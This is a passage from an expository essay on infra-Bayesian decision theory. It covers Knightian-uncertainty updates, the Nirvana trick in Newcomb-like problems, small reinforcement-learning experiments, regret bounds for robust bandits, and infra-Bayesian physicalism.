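Counting the reward expected in histories that didn't happen also lets the agent learn from evidence. Suppose distribution A gave the agent's observation a probability of 50% and distribution B gave it 1%, so the agent ought to pay more attention to A. If the update only multiplied the coming reward by these probabilities, the result under B could never exceed 0.01, and B would nearly always be the worst case. But the update also adds a term, b, for the histories that didn't happen. If the agent had expected an average reward of 0.6 in those histories, the total is 0.3 plus half the coming reward under A, and 0.594 plus a hundredth of the coming reward under B. A is then the worst case unless its coming reward is above about 0.59, so the agent mostly tries to do well under A. If the set contains only one distribution, b is the same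 for every choice, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

A drawback of this method is that b depends on what the agent wants and on what it would have done in the other branches, so its updated beliefs are no longer separate from its goals. One can also fairly ask why the agent should still care about a plan it made before it knew how the coin landed. Kosoy answers that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, and that consistency with the starting point is useful for a learning algorithm whose regret is measured from the start. She allows that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning. This is true of a logical inductor, whose early prices may be nonsense.

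### Newcomb's problem with both predictions allowed

The environments in an infra-Bayesian hypothesis respond to the agent's actions but not to its policy. The hypothesis represents a predictor by including one environment for each prediction the predictor might have made. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full in one environment and empty in the other, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which is real.

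An agent that only considers the worst case would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the worst case is $1,000 for taking both and $0 for taking one. Kosoy and Appel therefore add the "Nirvana trick", which gives unlimited reward to any history in which the agent acts differently from what the predictor expected.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
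| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never collects the unlimited reward, which only keeps impossible histories from being the worst case. Because the agent compares whole policies, it doesn't need a probability for its own choice. Unlike the agent with the two bills, it never has to divide by the probability of an act it won't perform.

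In this problem, as noted in a discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, the agent behaves just like an EDT agent that gives no credence to wrong predictions. The two agents differ in a version of the earlier problem where the predictor tosses a fair coin, instead of calculating a digit of π, to decide whether to ask for $100 or reward an agent that would have paid. After tails, she asks for the money, and an EDT agent refuses. For the infra-Bayesian agent, the environment with a prediction of "will pay" includes $5,000 from heads, which is the $10,000 reward weighted by the coin's probability of one half. Paying is worth 5,000 − 50 = $4,950 in that environment and contradicts the prediction in the other, so its worst case is $4,950. Refusing has a worst case of $0. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays, as an updateless agent would, although it has updated on the coin.

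If the predictor sometimes errs, the hypothesis has to specify where the error occurs. Unlimited reward for every mismatch between the agent's choice and the box would no longer work, because even a 1% chance of it would outweigh everything else. One can instead suppose that the predictor always reads the agent's policy correctly but then fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, and assign unlimited reward only to a misreading. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, the same as under EDT.

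A small chance of error can even help. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if she expects the agent to leave the small one on seeing the large one full. An agent that would leave the small box can still be in the environment where she expected it to take both. There it sees that the large box is empty and takes the $1,000 from the small one. Nothing it does contradicts her false prediction, so its worst case is $1,000. An agent that would take both boxes has the same worst case, so the two policies tie.

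If the predictor fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, an agent that would take one box has a 1% chance of seeing a full box even in the bad environment. It would then contradict the prediction by taking only that box, so the bad environment no longer counts toward its worst case. That worst case rises to about $990,000, against $11,000 for an agent that would take both. Because the reward for contradicting the prediction is unlimited, this works for any chance of error above zero. The recommendation therefore changes abruptly when the predictor becomes perfect, so this problem fails the friction test. A more elaborate version of the mathematics can represent even the case without errors. Kosoy and Appel also have a simpler version, in which a contradiction earns the maximum reward in every later round instead of an unlimited reward. It fits better with learning theory but covers fewer problems.

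Critics find the trick artificial and object that its conclusion is just the assumption it started with. Appel has since written that the trick follows naturally when the mathematics is put in its most elegant form. It still assumes the link between choice and prediction, without explaining how an agent could discover that link by examining the predictor's program.

The trick with unlimited reward also requires deterministic policies, because an agent that chose its actions by tossing a coin would sometimes contradict any definite prediction. The theory treats coins and random-number generators as part of the world, where they may be biased or other agents may read them. This is more realistic than assuming a private source of perfect randomness.

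### A small working version

Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. A program can't store an infinite set of distributions, so theirs stores and updates only the set's corners. This is enough because the worst case always occurs at a corner and the update never creates new corners.

As a check, they gave the program a single distribution and ran it on four two-armed bandits, where it behaved identically to an ordinary Bayesian learner.

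Aryal and colleagues then tested the program on Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1. The program chooses a probability of taking one box, and an imperfect predictor reads that probability before filling the opaque box. In the simulations, the program took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which is the same threshold that EDT gives for these prizes. Worst-case reasoning contributed little to this result, because the program already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to handle, and only had to compare policies instead of acts. Aryal and colleagues report that the program also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

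Their last experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the arm with the higher probability also occasionally loses 1,000, while in a "safe" world it never does. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents whose prior probability of a risky world was 99% or 1%. The table shows results for the agents that always pulled the arm they currently valued most, with regret measured against the best policy for the actual world.

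| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These numbers fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. Each such pull yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. In the typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian therefore pulled the trapped arm once and then stopped, while the badly mistaken Bayesian pulled it more than 60 times. Thompson sampling barely helped, with a median regret of 595.2.

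In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave higher rewards and then avoided it on about 99 of every 100 pulls. Its caution lost it about 39 points a run, while preventing a 1,000-point catastrophe in 1.5% of runs saves only about 15 points a run on average. The agent could not discover that it was being too careful, because the arm it kept pulling gives the same rewards in both kinds of world.

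The experiments are also very simple. The agent's choices don't affect the choices it faces later, there are only a few possible outcomes, and the agent considers only a few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues note that regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The experiments show that the theory can be implemented on a computer and that caution helps when the danger is real, but theorems are needed to settle whether such an agent can learn efficiently.

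### What a learner can guarantee

In a robust bandit, a learner plays T rounds against an adversary. The adversary first picks a true hypothesis h\* from the learner's class and keeps it secret. Each round, the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution in the credal set h\*(x), and the learner sees the outcome and receives a reward r. The adversary may react to everything that has happened so far. The standard of comparison is the best reward that h\* guarantees,

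V\* = max over x of min over P in h\*(x) of E_P[r],

and the learner's regret is T·V\* minus its expected total reward.

This standard is more lenient than the one Aryal and colleagues used. With the ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, V\* is 0.4, so always pulling the second arm incurs no regret even if the first has been paying 70% of the time. The learner is compared with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) don't compare the learner with the best action in hindsight because, when each episode involves a series of moves, regret by that measure must grow exponentially with the length of the series in some problems.

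Meeting the lenient standard can still require learning, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis in its class must earn about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the class also includes the hypothesis that the first arm always gives a reward with probability 0.7, and that hypothesis is true, the learner must eventually average about 0.7. The earlier agent stayed with the second arm forever because the ranges were its only hypothesis.

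In 2024, Kosoy proved that for a broad class of robust bandits, total regret needs to grow only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, total regret would be 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any problem in which an agent repeatedly acts, observes and is rewarded. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move but can only narrow down what people will do, especially since people may react to how it behaved before. Their main tool measures how much reward a learner must give up to tell the hypotheses apart. This measure has to treat hypotheses unequally, because "this arm pays between 30% and 70% of the time" fits any results that "this arm pays 50% of the time" would produce, but the reverse isn't true. Their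 algorithm estimates which hypotheses fit by imitating a prediction market, much as logical induction does.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret don't meet, but they determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow no faster than some power of T with exponent below 1. For robust bandits of Kosoy's kind, Appel and Kosoy reduce the regret bound's dependence on Z, the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, from Z² to Z. For T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions, they show that regret is at most about H√(S³AT), where the previous bound grew with T^(2/3). They don't limit the computation the learner needs, so it may be slow.

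### Where fast learning stops

Kosoy and Pathak found a case where the computation is manageable too. Arms and outcomes are points inside balls, in any number of dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy for each arm. For instance, if an outcome is two numbers, a hypothesis might fix their average sum for each arm but let the adversary choose their difference. The learner doesn't know the equations.

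The algorithm keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that contains the combinations of arm and average outcome it treats as possible. It picks the arm whose worst outcome within the region is best and plays it for a while. If the average outcome over that period falls outside the region, the algorithm expands the region to include it. Each expansion increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of expansions grows only with the logarithm of T. The starting region is small, which makes the learner optimistic about untried arms. The learner doesn't need to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but never does.

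In the simpler version, the learner plays each arm for a block of n rounds. A block that leads to an expansion may lose about n in total, while any other block loses about √n, because averages over n rounds are off by about 1/√n. There are about T/n blocks, so the regret is roughly

n + T/√n,

leaving out logarithms. This is lowest when n is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same size. Over a million rounds, both terms are 10,000. The better version ends a block as soon as the average outcome is clearly wrong, and this reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found that improvement, working from the researchers' notes. No learner can improve on √T except by logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already known.

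Kosoy and Pathak's learner runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of T and of the size of the problem's description. They also require its regret to grow no faster than T raised to a fixed power less than 1. If regret per round only had to approach zero eventually, any slow learner would qualify, because it could postpone its long calculations until they were short compared with the number of rounds that had passed.

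Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard: the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, the arms fill a general shape with flat faces, or the equations become slightly more complicated. A fast method for any of these versions would also solve thousands of problems for which nobody has found one. In each case, even a learner that knew the true hypothesis would have trouble finding the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. Weaker hypotheses therefore don't remove the need for computation, and an agent that can run only fast methods needs hypotheses that have the right shape as well as being partly true.

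### Too cautious?

An infra-Bayesian agent reasons about the worst case, but it doesn't plan around a meteor that might hit in the next minute and would kill it whatever it did. That hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. For disasters like this, that answers the usual complaint about worst-case reasoning, which is that almost anything might go wrong and it seems absurd to plan around such possibilities.

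Dangers that the agent can influence are more troublesome. Suppose there may be a saboteur, who can do as much damage as the available fuel allows. Burning all the fuel guarantees the agent a value of 0.2. Keeping it is worth 1 if there is no saboteur and, in the worst case, 0 if there is one. An agent that gives the saboteur a probability of 10% values keeping the fuel at 0.9, so it keeps the fuel. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the saboteur compares a worst case of 0 with a guaranteed 0.2, so it burns the fuel.

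So the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which uncertainties get probabilities, and the theory leaves that choice to the designer. In the trap experiment, for example, an agent with a prior over safe and risky worlds would have behaved like a Bayesian. I think this is the most serious practical weakness of infra-Bayesianism, because instead of choosing a prior, the designer has to decide which uncertainties to leave without one.

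Kosoy defends planning for the worst case because it provides guarantees. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis the agent can learn, the agent eventually earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees. Planning for the best case provides no comparable guarantee. Learning also makes the agent less cautious. An agent that considers both "these bits are unpredictable" and "these bits are usually 1" can bet on the bits now and then, and give up if it keeps losing. It gains a lot if the bits are usually 1 and risks little if they are unpredictable. But this defense assumes that the agent gets repeated rounds and can recover from its mistakes. Kosoy regards the problem of traps, where one mistake is permanent, as largely separate from the problem infra-Bayesianism addresses.

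### Something still has to be true

The guarantees also require at least one partial hypothesis to be true. If the second arm's probability of paying sometimes drops to 0.2, the agent with the ranges above is no longer guaranteed 0.4. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees nothing useful. Widening a credal set makes it more likely to include the truth but lowers the reward it guarantees. Infra-Bayesianism therefore still needs a realizability assumption, though a weaker one.

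An infra-Bayesian assumes only that the world has some simple properties worth exploiting. This is much easier to believe than the assumption a Bayesian with limited computation must make, that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute. That stronger assumption is false if the world contains the agent and others like it. Kosoy suggests starting with hypotheses that are too complicated to use and replacing each with a looser one that is easier to compute. If one of the original hypotheses is true, so is its replacement.

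A partial hypothesis can be enough to guide an agent's choices even when the world contains another agent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, suppose the hypothesis is that the other player cooperates in any round after one in which the agent cooperated, and may do anything otherwise. Always cooperating then guarantees 2 in every round after the first, while always defecting guarantees only 1. Alternating between the two guarantees an average of 1.5, because the other player may defect after each defection. An agent that trusts this hypothesis and cares about the long run will therefore cooperate, whereas an agent that considered only the hypothesis that anything can happen would defect. The cooperating agent has no model of how the other player thinks and no probabilities for most of what that player might do. Its hypothesis fits tit for tat and many other strategies,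 including some far too complicated for the agent to compute.

### Locating the agent in the physical world

In all of these models, the agent still receives observations and takes actions across a clean boundary. In November 2021, Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that tries to do without this boundary. *Infra-Bayesianism* describes the theory as a formal theory of naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent that is part of the physical world should form beliefs about that world.

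An agent like AIXI can't use a theory of physics as a complete hypothesis without a "bridge rule" that specifies which physical events are the agent's observations. This rule may be complicated even if the physics is simple. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) covers bridge rules, among other topics. In Kosoy's theory, a hypothesis describes the physical world and the outputs of programs together, and it can leave much of both unspecified. The theory uses the hypothesis to determine which programs the physical world is running. The agent is one of those programs, and its choice is one of the program's outputs.

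This approach seems to bring back the assumption that an agent knows its own code. An agent needs some specification of its program to ask where in the world that program is running. Software can get one by quining. It doesn't need to know its choice in advance, because it can leave the program's output open while it compares the possible choices. But a machine with a faulty memory may have an inaccurate record of the program it runs. It would then look for the wrong program, and a hypothesis that was vague about physics wouldn't correct that mistake.
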